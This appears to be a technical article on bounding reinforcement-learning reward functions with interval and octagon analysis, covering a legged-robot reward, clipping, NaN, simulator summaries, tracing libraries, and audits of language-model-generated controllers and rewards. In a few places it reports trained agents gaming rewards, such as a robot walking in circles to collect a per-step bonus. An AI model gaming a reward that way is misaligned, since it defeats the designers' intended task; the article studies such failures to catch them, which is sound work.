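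If the analyser only splits the box [−1, 1]⁴, its bounds on the tilt penalty converge to [0, 16], the range on the whole box. This is wider than the true range because many of the small boxes contain no unit quaternion. The analyser should discard any box where the squares of the components can't sum to 1. For example, if w and x are both in [0.8, 1], the sum is at least 1.28. The analyser can also shrink boxes. If x lies in [0.8, 1], w² is at most 0.36, so w must lie in [−0.6, 0.6]. The number of remaining boxes grows like k³ instead of k⁴, because the unit sphere is three-dimensional.

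Many equation solvers also work by discarding, shrinking and splitting boxes. *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision* compares two of them, IbexSolve and RealPaver, with a symbolic solver on a large collection of equations. Both were faster overall than the symbolic solver, and IbexSolve was faster than RealPaver, though none was fastest on every problem. In rare cases IbexSolve appeared to miss solutions, even though the method is supposed to find them all. A range computed by splitting can likewise be wrong if the program discards a box it should have kept.

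#### Coordinates with unit length built in

A change of coordinates avoids the extra dimension altogether. At least one of a quaternion's four numbers is the largest in absolute value, and dividing the others by it gives three numbers in [−1, 1]. *Decoy and disclosure radii of invariant shape descriptors* (2026) uses this fact to cover all rotations with four boxes of the form [−1, 1]³. If w is the largest, the quaternion is

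(1, u₁, u₂, u₃) / √(1 + u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

which has length 1 for every u. Splitting these boxes takes 4k³ evaluations, and the bounds converge to the true range without any discarding.

For the tilt penalty, one interval evaluation on each of the four boxes gives the exact range without splitting (worked by hand). When w is the largest, s = a/(a + b), where a = u₁² + u₂² lies in [0, 2] and b = 1 + u₃² lies in [1, 2]. The rewriting that made a foot's share of the force exact turns this into 1/(1 + b/a), which gives [0, 2/3] for s. The analyser has to treat a = 0 separately, where s is 0. The penalty 1 − (2s − 1)² then lies in [0, 1]. The box for z gives the same result, and the boxes for x and y give [1/3, 1] for s and [0, 1] for the penalty.

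A set of orientations can also be described with a ball instead of a box. *Geometric Reachability for Attitude Control Systems via Contraction Theory* (2025) uses balls to bound the future orientations and turning speeds of a rotating body, with a measure of distance suited to rotations. A ball of orientations around upright would limit the tilt, and therefore the penalty. If every orientation in the ball is within 30 degrees of upright, the penalty is at most sin²(30°) = 0.25 (worked by hand).

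## A complete walking reward: calls into the simulator and numerical libraries

The rotation functions in the previous section are short pieces of Python that an analyser can read. But a walking reward depends mostly on speeds, joint positions and contact forces, which come from a physics simulator that the reward code only calls. Rofunc's copy of the ANYmal task adds up 13 terms, nearly all of which use these readings. The analysis below starts by assuming nothing about the simulator, so every speed, height and force may be any real number.

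### Bounding the 13 terms

Two terms reward the robot for matching a command. If c₁ and c₂ are the commanded forward and sideways speeds and v₁ and v₂ the actual ones, the first term is

exp(−((c₁ − v₁)² + (c₂ − v₂)²)/0.25)

The exponent is never positive, so the term lies in (0, 1] for any velocity at all, and intervals give exactly this range. The second term has the same form for the turning speed. (In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential rounds to 0 once the speed is wrong by about 5 metres per second, so the range becomes [0, 1].)

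Comparisons and clips can also produce bounded values from unknown readings. A knee counts as touching something if the contact force on it exceeds 1, so the number of knees in contact lies in [0, 4] whatever the forces are. The code computes each motor torque from joint positions and speeds, but clips it to ±80 before use. It applies neither a comparison nor a clip to the squared speeds, so they have no such bound.

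The reward code reads its weights from a configuration file and multiplies every one of them by the length of a time step, 0.02 seconds. The weights that Makoviychuk and colleagues publish for ANYmal also include this factor. The table uses their weights, and the air-time range comes from the octagon analysis of the stored counters (worked by hand):

| Term | Range before weighting | Weight | Contribution to one step |
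|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | (0, 1] | 1 | (0, 0.02] |
| Turning speed | (0, 1] | 0.5 | (0, 0.01] |
| Time in the air, four feet | [−1.84, 77.92] | 2 | [−0.074, 3.117] |
| Vertical speed, squared | [0, ∞) | −4 | (−∞, 0] |
| Roll and pitch speeds, squared | [0, ∞) | −0.05 | (−∞, 0] |
| Changes in joint speed, squared | [0, ∞) | −0.001 | (−∞, 0] |
| Changes in action, squared | [0, ∞) | −0.25 | (−∞, 0] |
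| Torques, squared | [0, 76800] | −0.00002 | [−0.031, 0] |
| Knees in contact | [0, 4] | −0.001 | [−0.00008, 0] |
| Stumbling feet | [0, 4] | not published | at most 0 |
| Tilt, squared | [0, ∞) | not published | at most 0 |
| Height error, squared | [0, ∞) | not published | at most 0 |
| Hip deviation | [0, ∞) | not published | at most 0 |

The last four rows assume that the missing weights are zero or negative. The total then has no lower limit, but it can't exceed 0.02 + 0.01 + 3.117 = 3.147. This is the true upper limit for the input box, because the readings are independent, so a single step can combine perfect tracking, no penalties and four very late landings.

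The action term depends on the agent, not the simulator. The task's code doesn't clip the actions before it squares their changes, so this penalty has the same weakness as the mountain car's. If the caller keeps all 12 actions in [−1, 1], the term lies in [−0.24, 0].

Torque is the only penalty in the table that the code itself bounds usefully. Full torque on all 12 joints gives a penalty of 0.031 per step, slightly more than the reward for perfect tracking. The size of this penalty is hard to see from the weight alone, because the tiny weight multiplies a large square. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide to a related framework, uses −0.0001 as its example weight for torques. With that weight and ANYmal's torque limits, the penalty could be five times as large as the guide's two tracking rewards combined.

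#### A sign error

The upper limit depends on the signs of the weights, and the published penalty weights can't be copied unchanged into the configuration file. Makoviychuk and colleagues put the minus sign in the formula for each penalty and print a positive weight, such as 4 for vertical speed. The code omits these minus signs, so its configuration file needs −4. If someone enters 4 instead, the robot gets more reward the faster it bounces up and down. Range analysis catches this error because the upper limit jumps from 3.147 to infinity.

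If the analyser doesn't have the configuration file, it has to treat the weights as unknown too, so it can't bound the total in either direction.

### How much of the bound an agent could collect

Air time accounts for 99 per cent of the upper limit, and halving its weight would only reduce this to 98 per cent. The bound covers a single step, however, and reaching it requires a 20-second hover, so the term is harder to exploit than these percentages suggest.

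Over an episode, the polyhedral invariant gives landings a much lower maximum reward than tracking. With the reward for turning speed included, the maximum total for the episode is 33.1, of which air time contributes 9 per cent (worked by hand).

A term with a small range can also be unsafe. The tracking reward never exceeds 0.02 per step, but a robot that stands still when the command is 0.5 metres per second gets exp(−1), or 37 per cent, of that maximum with no risk of falling, so an agent might learn to stand still. The range for the whole input box doesn't show this, but running the analysis with the speed fixed at 0 and the command at 0.5 does.

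A term's weight, whether it is large or small, doesn't show how much the term contributes to the reward. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) gives a humanoid an air-time bonus with the same form as ANYmal's, with a threshold of 0.25 seconds and a weight of 2,000, and adds 300 for every step in which the robot stays alive. A flight of 0.4 seconds therefore adds as much reward as surviving one more step. The air-time formula has no cap, so its upper limit again depends on how long an episode can last.

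#### Event rewards and the length of a step

Multiplying by the step length makes the reward for a landing depend on the control frequency. According to mjlab's *Rewards*, the documentation of a newer robot-learning framework, this scaling makes the total for an episode independent of the control frequency, so a task at 50 steps per second has the same expected return as one at 200. This works for terms such as tracking, which the robot earns at every step, but a landing is a single event. If ANYmal ran at 200 steps per second with the same weights, a landing after 0.7 seconds would earn 0.002 instead of 0.008, and the robot would not land more often to make up the difference.

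The limit for air time over an episode would fall from 3.12 to 0.78, while the limit for tracking would stay near 30 (calculated by hand). The one-step bound doesn't show this change, because both its parts shrink by the same factor and air time still makes up 99 per cent of the bound.

### Clipping the total

ANYmal's code does two more things with the total:

```
total = max(total, 0)
total = total + w_term * reset * ~timeout
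```

The first line turns (−∞, 3.147] into [0, 3.147]. This range is exact, but its lower end comes entirely from the clip, so it gives no information about the penalties. At a vertical speed of 0.61 metres per second, the vertical-speed penalty alone cancels the reward for perfect tracking. On a step without a landing bonus, bouncing faster than that does not reduce the reward further.

Designers may accept this because, without the clip, an untrained robot that collects negative rewards at every step can stop them most quickly by falling over and ending the episode. With a floor of zero, falling early never increases the total reward. In LeggedGym-Ex, the clip is optional, and the *legged robot config* lists it as on by default.

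Clipping can invalidate an argument about sums, because it removes negative step rewards that would have offset positive ones. But the limit of 33.1 per episode still holds here. Short hops may no longer reduce the total, but each landing that earns a reward still has 0.5 seconds subtracted from its flight time, so the gains from one foot still add up to at most 19.48 before weighting.

#### The termination term

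The second line adds a penalty when an episode ends for any reason other than running out of time. It comes after the clip, so it can make the reward negative. The code also multiplies the penalty's weight by 0.02. LeggedGym-Ex suggests weights from −1 to −10, and with −10 the final range is [−0.2, 3.147] (worked by hand). The penalty for a fall then cancels the reward from about seven steps of perfect tracking, not counting the future rewards the robot loses.

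This assumes that `~` means "not". It does for Boolean arrays in PyTorch, but for integer arrays it flips every bit, which turns 0 into −1 and 1 into −2. The 0.2 penalty for falling would then become a 0.2 bonus. The task inherits the `timeout` array from another class, so an analyser given only the reward code has to allow for both types, which widens the range to [−0.2, 3.547].

Isaac Lab has a function for the same purpose that counts how many termination conditions the robot has met. According to its documentation, it returns 2 if two conditions hold at once, so a bound computed as if it could return only 0 or 1 would be too small.

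#### Clips with an upper limit

*MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a paper on a library of robot tasks, describes the same step, clipping the weighted sum of reward terms so that the total stays non-negative. The reward also clips its air-time term to between 0 and T_max − T_min, where T_max and T_min are the longest and shortest flights that count. If T_max is 0.5 seconds and T_min is 0.2, intervals bound the term by [0, 0.3] for each foot, even when the air time is unknown. For ANYmal, bounding the air-time term required an invariant of the whole simulation loop.

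Clipping the total on both sides is less informative. Suppose a programmer writes `clip(total, 0, 10000)`, with an upper limit so large that the total never reaches it in practice. The analysis returns [0, 10000] even if it has no information about the terms, so the bound is always sound and finite. It returns the same range with the sign error from above. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward bound of 10000 limits the return to a million, while a bound of 3.147 limits it to 315 and would catch many more wrong predictions by a value network.

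The remedy is to print the range just before the clip as well. Some libraries keep only the range after the clip. For example, PyTorch's *RewardClipping* clips a reward and also updates the task's declared range, which amounts to applying the interval rule for clipping automatically. If the declared range was unbounded, it becomes bounded.

### Unknown results

So far the analysis has treated each reading as an arbitrary real number. This requires some assumptions, though fewer than any other method.

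First, an unstable simulation can make the reward NaN, and clipping doesn't remove it because PyTorch's `clip` returns NaN when given NaN. A sound analysis of ANYmal's reward with unknown readings should therefore report "[0, 3.147] or NaN" before the termination term is added. LeggedGym-Ex lists division by zero, logarithms and overflow as causes of NaN rewards, and suggests replacing NaN with 0 by calling `nan_to_num`. By default, that function also replaces infinity with the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which gives a finite bound too large to be useful.

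Second, a call can change variables other than the one that receives its result. ANYmal's code creates the array of joint positions once, as a view of the simulator's memory. Later it calls a `refresh` function and ignores the return value, but the call still changes the joint positions. After a reset, the code sets each joint to between 0.5 and 1.5 times its default angle. An analyser that assumed calls have no side effects would keep that range for the whole episode and compute a finite but incorrect bound on the hip penalty.

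The safe rule is for the analyser to discard all facts about any memory the simulator can write to. It can keep its facts about the air-time counters, because they are in an ordinary PyTorch array that the reward code creates. Without that information about the array, the analyser could not keep the invariant from one step to the next, and it would find no upper limit for the total.

### Summaries

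An engineer summarising a call can sometimes take the numbers from the simulator's settings. LeggedGym-Ex limits the linear and angular speed of every body to 1,000 by default. If ANYmal's task had the same setting, its vertical-speed penalty would lie in [−80,000, 0] (worked by hand). That bound is finite, but next to a tracking reward of 0.03 it is hardly more useful than minus infinity. The engineer could instead assume a limit of 3 metres per second, which gives [−0.72, 0], but would then have to justify it for a robot that falls off a step or gets a hard push.

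On another reward in the LeggedGym-Ex guide, a loose summary is enough to expose a problem. The guide's example for energy efficiency is

forward speed / (power + 0.01)

clipped below at 0, where the power is a sum of absolute values and so is never negative. With the speed limit of 1,000, the term can reach 100,000. The denominator causes this, since it can be as small as 0.01. A limp robot that slides forward at 1 metre per second with no power earns 100. After the guide's weight of 0.1, that is ten times the largest reward for tracking the commanded speed. The guide introduces the constant only to avoid division by zero, but it also sets the size of the largest reward.

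#### When a summary fails

Isaac Lab's penalty for exceeding motor torque limits shows how a plausible summary can fail. For each joint, the function takes the absolute difference between the torque the controller computed and the torque the motor applied. If the motor clips the computed torque to its limit, the difference is the amount by which the computed torque exceeds that limit.

Suppose the limit is 80 and the computed torque lies in [−100, 100]. A summary could give only the two ranges, or it could also state that the applied torque is the computed torque after clipping. The results are as follows (worked by hand):

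| Summary | Range of the penalty for one joint |
|---|---|
| Both torques unknown | [0, ∞) |
| Computed in [−100, 100], applied in [−80, 80] | [0, 180] |
| Applied torque is the clipped computed torque | [0, 20] |

The last row needs octagons. The two torques differ by at most 20 in each of the three cases of the clip, and the join keeps that constraint, so the range is exact.

But a warning in the source code limits the function to "explicit actuators", for which Isaac Lab calculates the torque in Python. With implicit actuators, the physics engine calculates the torque internally and Isaac Lab can't read it back, so the relation in the summary doesn't describe what the motor did. Switching a robot from explicit to implicit actuators changes a setting but not the reward code, so the bound of 20 would remain even though nothing would justify it.

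Isaac Lab's height penalty can adjust the target height to the terrain by averaging the heights of the points where a sensor's rays hit the ground. If the sensor reports infinity for a ray that hits nothing, a single miss makes both the average and the penalty infinite. A summary that bounds ray heights between −1 and 1 metre would leave out this case.

One protection is a runtime assertion that stops the program when a reading leaves the range stated in its summary. The assertion can't prove the summary, but it ensures that the bound is correct for every step that passes the check.

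### Analysing the library too

An analyser could also follow the call into the library. Mopsa, an open-source analyser that Miné and colleagues develop, can analyse Python code together with the C code it calls. If a function's source is available, nobody has to write or maintain a summary of it. This suits a reward that calls a small C routine, for instance to compute a distance.

ANYmal's reward is much harder to bound. PyTorch's numerical code is mostly in C++ and CUDA, the language of NVIDIA's graphics processors, rather than C. The simulator runs on PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine, which was closed-source until recently. Even with the source, an analysis would probably not give tight bounds. A contact solver repeats nonlinear calculations until they settle, and each step starts from the positions and speeds that the last one produced. An interval analysis of such a loop would lose precision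 through both the dependency problem and widening.

### Bounding a traced graph

An analyser can avoid reading the source code of PyTorch or JAX (Google's library for numerical computing) by tracing the reward function. Tracing runs the function once with placeholder inputs and records a graph of known operations, such as additions, exponentials and clips. The analyser can then process the graph in order, using one transfer function per operation. This relies on the operations behaving as documented.

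Tracing also handles code that is hard to analyse from its source. LeggedGym-Ex builds the name of each reward function from a word in the configuration file and looks the function up when the program starts, so a source analyser would have to work out which functions the loop calls. A trace contains the functions that ran, with their weights filled in, and unrolls loops such as the one over four feet. The resulting graph is valid only for the configuration that was traced.

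ANYmal's reward is well suited to tracing because it contains no `if`. It multiplies terms by comparisons instead, so the term for a foot that hasn't landed is multiplied by 0, and one graph covers every case. The guide's NaN check, however, uses an ordinary `if` that depends on the reward. A simple trace would record only the branch that the example input took, so a bound on that graph could miss the other branch. PyTorch's current compiler avoids this by ending one graph at such a test and starting another, and JAX stops with an error.

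Stored variables remain a limitation because a trace covers only one call, so the air time at the start of the call is an input. If the analyser gives that input the range [0, ∞), the total has no upper limit. The loop analysis therefore has to run first to supply the range [0, 19.96]. The graph then gives 3.117 for the four feet, as before.

#### Tools for graphs

PyTorch's compiler already contains an interval analysis, mainly to bound array sizes and indices, for example to decide whether 32-bit integers are large enough for them. It uses ordinary interval arithmetic, but using it to bound a reward would require connecting it to ranges for the simulator's readings.

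The library auto_LiRPA, designed for checking neural networks, does more than intervals. It bounds each node of a PyTorch graph above and below by linear functions of the input. The joint-limit penalty shows what this can gain. For a joint position q in [−3, 3] with limits of −2 and 2, the two overshoots are max(−2 − q, 0) and max(q − 2, 0). Inside each maximum is a number between −5 and 1. On that interval, the straight line from 0 to 1 lies above the maximum, which gives

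first overshoot ≤ (3 − q)/6

second overshoot ≤ (3 + q)/6

When the analyser adds the two lines, q cancels and the sum is at most 1. Neither overshoot is negative, so the range is [0, 1], which is exact (worked by hand). Unlike octagons, this method needs no special rule for storing the sum. However, the lines need two finite end points, so an unknown reading has no such line and the method can do no better than intervals.

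Two libraries work on JAX programs. One of them, immrax, turns a function of numbers into a function of intervals, and can also use derivatives, as in the mean-value form. It would give the exact range of the tracking terms, in which each speed occurs once. AutoBound computes polynomials that lie above and below a function on a given interval. For a speed error e of at most 0.1 metres per second in one direction, the tightest such polynomials for the tracking term are

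1 − 4e² ≤ exp(−e²/0.25) ≤ 1 − 3.92e²

(worked by hand). At e = 0.1, the reward lies between 0.96 and 0.961. These polynomials also show how quickly the reward falls close to perfect tracking, which a range does not.

#### Where the trace stops

How much of the computation a trace can cover depends on the simulator. MuJoCo, another physics engine, has a version called MJX with two implementations. In the first, the physics is a JAX program, so a trace can continue through the simulation step, but the analysis must then handle all the problems of a contact solver. The second uses Warp, NVIDIA's system for writing GPU code. According to MuJoCo's documentation, this implementation has no automatic differentiation and there are no immediate plans to add it. A method that needs derivatives must therefore treat the simulation step as another unknown call.

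Version 1.0 of *MuJoCo Playground* replaced JAX with PyTorch and runs its physics in MuJoCo or MuJoCo Warp (Tabanpour, Howell and colleagues, 2026). Version 0.2 could use the JAX physics. JAX tools such as immrax and AutoBound therefore suit tasks written for version 0.2, and auto_LiRPA, which works with PyTorch, is the more natural choice for version 1.0. With any of these tools, an engineer who uses the Warp physics still needs a summary for every reading taken from it.

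### Learned models of the simulator

If nobody can analyse or summarise the simulator, a neural network can imitate it. CAROL, a method from 2023, learns a model of the environment while it trains the agent. It runs abstract interpretation through the agent and the model together, aiming to guarantee a lower bound on the agent's return under disturbed observations. The result also serves as a training signal, so the agent learns to be robust in a way that the analysis can confirm.

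The guarantee covers the real simulator only if the model's errors stay within a stated limit. That limit is estimated from samples, so the guarantee is statistical and weaker than the other bounds here, which are sound. Suppose a learned model predicts that ANYmal's vertical speed stays within 0.5 metres per second, with an error of at most 0.1 on all the test data. The bound on the vertical-speed penalty, worked out by hand, would then be 0.029 per step, slightly less than the reward for perfect tracking. A fall at 2 metres per second, of a kind the test data didn't include, would give a penalty of 0.32.

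## Interval analysis of 174 controllers written by a language model

No published study seems to have measured range analysis on rewards that a language model wrote. Siboni, Kiamousavi and Scharifi (2026), in *LLM-Driven Heuristic Synthesis for Industrial Process Control*, come closest. They ran an interval analyser on 174 Python programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model. These programs are controllers, not rewards. They choose the settings of a steel-rolling mill. But the code closely resembles reward code, because each program is a short function that applies arithmetic, clipping, branches and numpy calls to continuous quantities such as temperature and force. (Numpy is Python's standard library for numerical arrays.)

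In hot rolling, a heated slab of steel passes between rollers several times until it reaches a target thickness. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to reduce the slab's height (0 to 50 mm, in steps of 0.1 mm), how long to wait (1 to 120 seconds) and how fast to roll. It receives a mask, an array of 501 zeros and ones that marks which height reductions are physically possible.

### The analyser and its input box

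The input box has ten variables. Six of them matter below:

| Variable | Range |
|---|---|
| Current thickness | [5, 110] mm |
| Target thickness | [5, 15] mm |
| Limit on the height reduction | [20, 50] mm |
| Temperature | [800, 1523] K |
| Target temperature | [1073, 1273] K |
| Rolling force | [−100, 4,000,000] N |

The analyser walks through the program's syntax tree, the nested structure of expressions and statements that Python builds from the source. It computes an interval for every intermediate variable, using the same rules as for the pendulum reward, and joins the results of both branches at each `if`. It then checks whether each of the three outputs stays inside its permitted range.

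For 55 per cent of the controllers, the analyser could not confirm that the height reduction stays within bounds. Separate syntax checks found unguarded divisions in 45 per cent. The whole audit, which also includes a solver and random tests, took a median of 0.05 seconds, so an engineer could run it on every program a model proposes.

The percentages are based on only 16 searches. One produced 18 of the 174 controllers, and a series of 15 shorter ones produced the other 156. Within a search, Gemini revised its earlier programs, so the same coding pattern could appear in many of them. A newer model might write code that triggers more or fewer warnings.

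### Why the height reduction is the hard output

Siboni and colleagues print an excerpt from their best controller, and its height calculation comes to this:

```
left = thickness - target
if left < limit: cut = 0.5 * left
else: cut = thickness * (1 - exp(-strain))
```

The variable `strain` is 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the size of the grains in the steel. The same excerpt sets the waiting time to 1 second unless the slab is more than 25 degrees too hot, in which case the time rises with the excess from 5 to 40 seconds. The speed setting is 2, 5 or 6. Interval analysis of the excerpt gives these ranges (worked by hand):

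| Output | Permitted | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | [1, 120] s | [1, 40] s |
| Speed setting | [1, 6] | [2, 6] |
| Height reduction, before the mask | [0, 50] mm | [−5, 60.6] mm |

All three ranges are exact for the input box. The waiting time is safe because the code clips the temperature error before using it. The height reduction does leave its permitted range at this point, so a more precise domain can't remove the warning. For example, a slab 110 mm thick with coarse grains gets a proposed cut of 60.6 mm, and only the later step that uses the mask brings it back into range.

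The analyser therefore has to model the masking step. It has rules for clipping, minimum, maximum and rounding, but some controllers pick the permitted reduction closest to the proposed one with numpy's `where` and `argmin`, which work on whole arrays. Missing rules for these functions probably explain many of the warnings. A rule for `where` would be short, because the function lists the positions of the ones in the mask, and every position lies between 0 and 500, which is the permitted range in steps of 0.1 mm.

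The summary holds only if the mask contains at least one 1, because otherwise `argmin` receives an empty array and raises an error, which crashes the controller. The mask excludes any reduction larger than the mill's limit, 70 per cent of the thickness, or the thickness minus the target. A reduction of 0 is therefore possible exactly when the thickness is at least the target.

### The missing relation

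The input box doesn't guarantee this. Siboni and colleagues use the subtraction to show how the analyser works. With thickness in [5, 110] and target in [5, 15], the analyser computes [−10, 105] for the remaining reduction. The interval is exact for the box, but its lower end comes from a slab 5 mm thick with a target of 15 mm, which is already too thin.

Their random tests draw only slabs at least as thick as the target. An octagon could express this assumption as a constraint on the two variables, and the range would then be [0, 105]. The largest reduction that the mask allows would change from [−10, 50] to [0, 50] mm (worked out by hand), so the mask would always contain a one and `argmin` would never receive an empty array.

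The octagon helps less if a controller uses the ratio of the two thicknesses. Interval division gives [1/3, 22], so the ratio's logarithm, a standard measure of strain in rolling, might be as low as −1.1. The constraint doesn't tighten this range, because octagons have no exact rule for division. If the ratio is rewritten as 1 + (thickness − target)/target, intervals can use the octagon's range for the difference and give [1, 22], which is exact, so the logarithm is never negative (worked by hand).

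### Warnings and random tests

Like Astrée's alarms, these warnings can appear even when no input violates the property. For the best controller, the interval layer passed eight of nine checks and gave one warning, while none of the 207 test inputs produced a failure. The inputs were 200 random ones and seven edge cases that the researchers chose, such as a slab 0.1 mm above its target.

A controller that fails on 1 per cent of inputs has a 13 per cent chance of passing all 200 random tests (worked by hand), and rarer failures are much easier to miss. The solver layer found a counterexample, at a force close to zero, to the rule that a higher rolling force should mean a lower speed. Only about one in 3,600 random forces is below 1,000 newtons, so 200 tests have roughly a 5 per cent chance of including one. Siboni and colleagues regard this counterexample as degenerate because the rule holds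 at realistic forces.

The warnings about division need the same care. A syntax check detects whether the code protects a divisor, but it doesn't compute the divisor's range. Dividing by the target grain size is safe without protection because that variable lies in [5, 25], so the interval layer could dismiss such warnings. Dividing by the rolling force is riskier. Its interval contains zero, partly because the simulator uses −100 as a placeholder before the first pass, and the interval includes every value between the placeholder and the real forces.

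Faults of this kind occur in generated code. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examines 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in code from seven language models and repeatedly finds missing boundary checks and arithmetic faults. In numpy, dividing by zero usually returns infinity or NaN with only a warning, so reward code with this fault may keep running.

#### Inputs outside the box

Siboni and colleagues also tested the controllers on conditions outside the audited ranges. With a height-reduction limit of 60 mm, above the audited maximum of 50 mm, controllers from one search crashed in five episodes because they read past the end of the 501-entry array. In an interval analysis, a position equal to ten times the limit lies in [200, 500] on the original box but reaches 600 on the larger one.

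A controller can also perform badly without breaking any bound. On targets of 2 to 4 mm, which are also outside the box, the best controller from the first search averaged −17.2 points, while a simple hand-written one averaged 33.1.

### Defects in the audit tool

Auditing many programs also exposes faults in the analyser. Siboni and colleagues report, among other defects, that the tool crashed when it converted an unbounded interval to an integer. Python has no integer for infinity, so `int()` raises an error. The correct transfer function leaves infinite endpoints unchanged. Unbounded intervals come from unknown calls and from divisors that may be zero, so this crash tends to affect the programs that most need checking.

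The more serious defect was in the solver layer, which uses the SMT solver Z3. It produced false proofs from stale values. The following two lines illustrate the danger:

```
cut = 0
cut = argmin(abs(options - wanted))
```

If the translator can't express the second line and skips it, `cut` still has the value 0. Z3 then correctly proves that 0 never exceeds the mill's limit, but the proof applies to a different program. To remain sound, an analyser that can't interpret an assignment must discard all facts about the assigned variable, just as it must discard facts about memory that a simulator may overwrite.

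Branches need the same caution. Suppose the code sets `cut` to 0 when the slab is almost finished and calls `argmin` otherwise. Using only the branch that the tool can translate would again give a false proof. The tool's published method drops such a variable and checks the property by random testing instead.

An analyser that crashes gives no result, but one that returns a false proof appears to have succeeded. Soundness depends on the whole tool, including how it treats code it doesn't support, so correct rules for addition and multiplication don't guarantee it. An engineer who writes a small analyser for rewards should make it return "unknown" by default for any operation it doesn't recognise.

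Established tools have bugs too. *Checkification* (2025) tests analysers by turning their conclusions into run-time checks. It found no bugs in the most mature domains it tested, but found some in experimental ones, including a partly developed polyhedra domain. The same method is easy to apply to rewards, because a training run computes millions of them. Any reward outside the analyser's range means that either the analyser has a bug or an input was outside the box.

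### How often analysers finish on other code

Most other measurements concern C and C++, and in several of them the most common problem is that the tool can't analyse the program at all. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026) ran Eva, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, on 355 C files. Eva succeeded on 145 of them (40.8 per cent), with an average of 0.29 alarms per analysed file. The average over all 355 files is 0.12, because each failed analysis counts as zero alarms. The 0.29 figure is the one to use, since a failed analysis doesn't show that a file is free of alarms.

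*The Illusion of Safety* (2026) checked 8,918 C++ programs, some written by people and some by language models, with a tool that searches for violations up to a limited number of loop iterations. The tool could not parse 56.5 per cent of them. The researchers switched off its check for division by zero because unbounded inputs would have caused false positives. Limiting each input to a range, as the input box for steel rolling does, avoids many of these false positives.

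The Linux kernel runs small programs called eBPF programs only after a verifier has tracked the range of possible values in each register and proved certain safety properties. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, had a language model write 100 such programs for controlling network traffic. The verifier accepted 63 at the first attempt and another 19 after the model received the error messages. The most common causes of rejection were floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel forbids, and missing checks for division by zero. Almost every reward program uses floating-point arithmetic, so the acceptance rate doesn't carry over to rewards, but sending warnings back to the model could work for them too.

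A verifier's rejection, like a warning, may be false. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) gives five safe programs that the standard verifier rejects. The verifier keeps an interval and a record of known bits for each value. If the interval contains only 5 but the known bits are those of an even number, no value fits both and the branch is unreachable. The standard verifier still explores such branches, so it rejects these programs because of code that can never run. Comparing the interval with the known bits fixes all five cases.

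#### Restricting the language

Another way to avoid unknown operations is to restrict the language in which the model writes code. In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) first let an agent edit a caching program freely. One of its ten versions contained a memory error that testing never triggered. They then confined the model to a small language with numbers, arithmetic, conditionals, bounded loops and built-in mathematical functions. Trusted library code supplied running averages and other stored statistics. In a scheduling task, the restricted search saved 1.7 times as much money as an unrestricted one.

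The language guarantees memory safety and termination but not the range of an output. It would still suit range analysis well, because the analyser would need one rule for each operation and one summary for each library function, and it could return a result for every array call.

### Checks on generated rewards

Researchers who generate rewards rely on other checks. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, the system Eureka trains an agent with each candidate reward and ranks the results by a separate measure of success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) first tests whether the code runs and returns an output of the right shape and type, a test that a reward with a misplaced sign passes.

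*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a generated reward that gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect it and completed the task only about 5 per cent of the time. The term's range is only [0, 0.02] per step, but over an assumed episode of 500 steps it could add up to 10, ten times an assumed completion bonus of 1 (calculated by hand). As with the air-time reward, the analysis has to bound the total over an episode to reveal the problem.

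Some systems request a range in the prompt. *RDA* (2026) tells the model to scale each component to [0, 1] before adding them up, and an interval analyser could check whether the code complies. Suppose the model writes `1 - dist/2` for a distance that may reach 3 metres. Interval analysis (worked by hand) gives the exact range [−0.5, 1], so the component breaks the instruction. Clipping it at 0 would satisfy the instruction but remove any incentive to approach from beyond 2 metres. The prompt in *RF-Agent* (2026) warns that wrong bounds may hinder learning and suggests transformations such as the exponential. The component `exp(-dist/2)` stays in (0, 1] at any distance and still rises as the robot gets closer.
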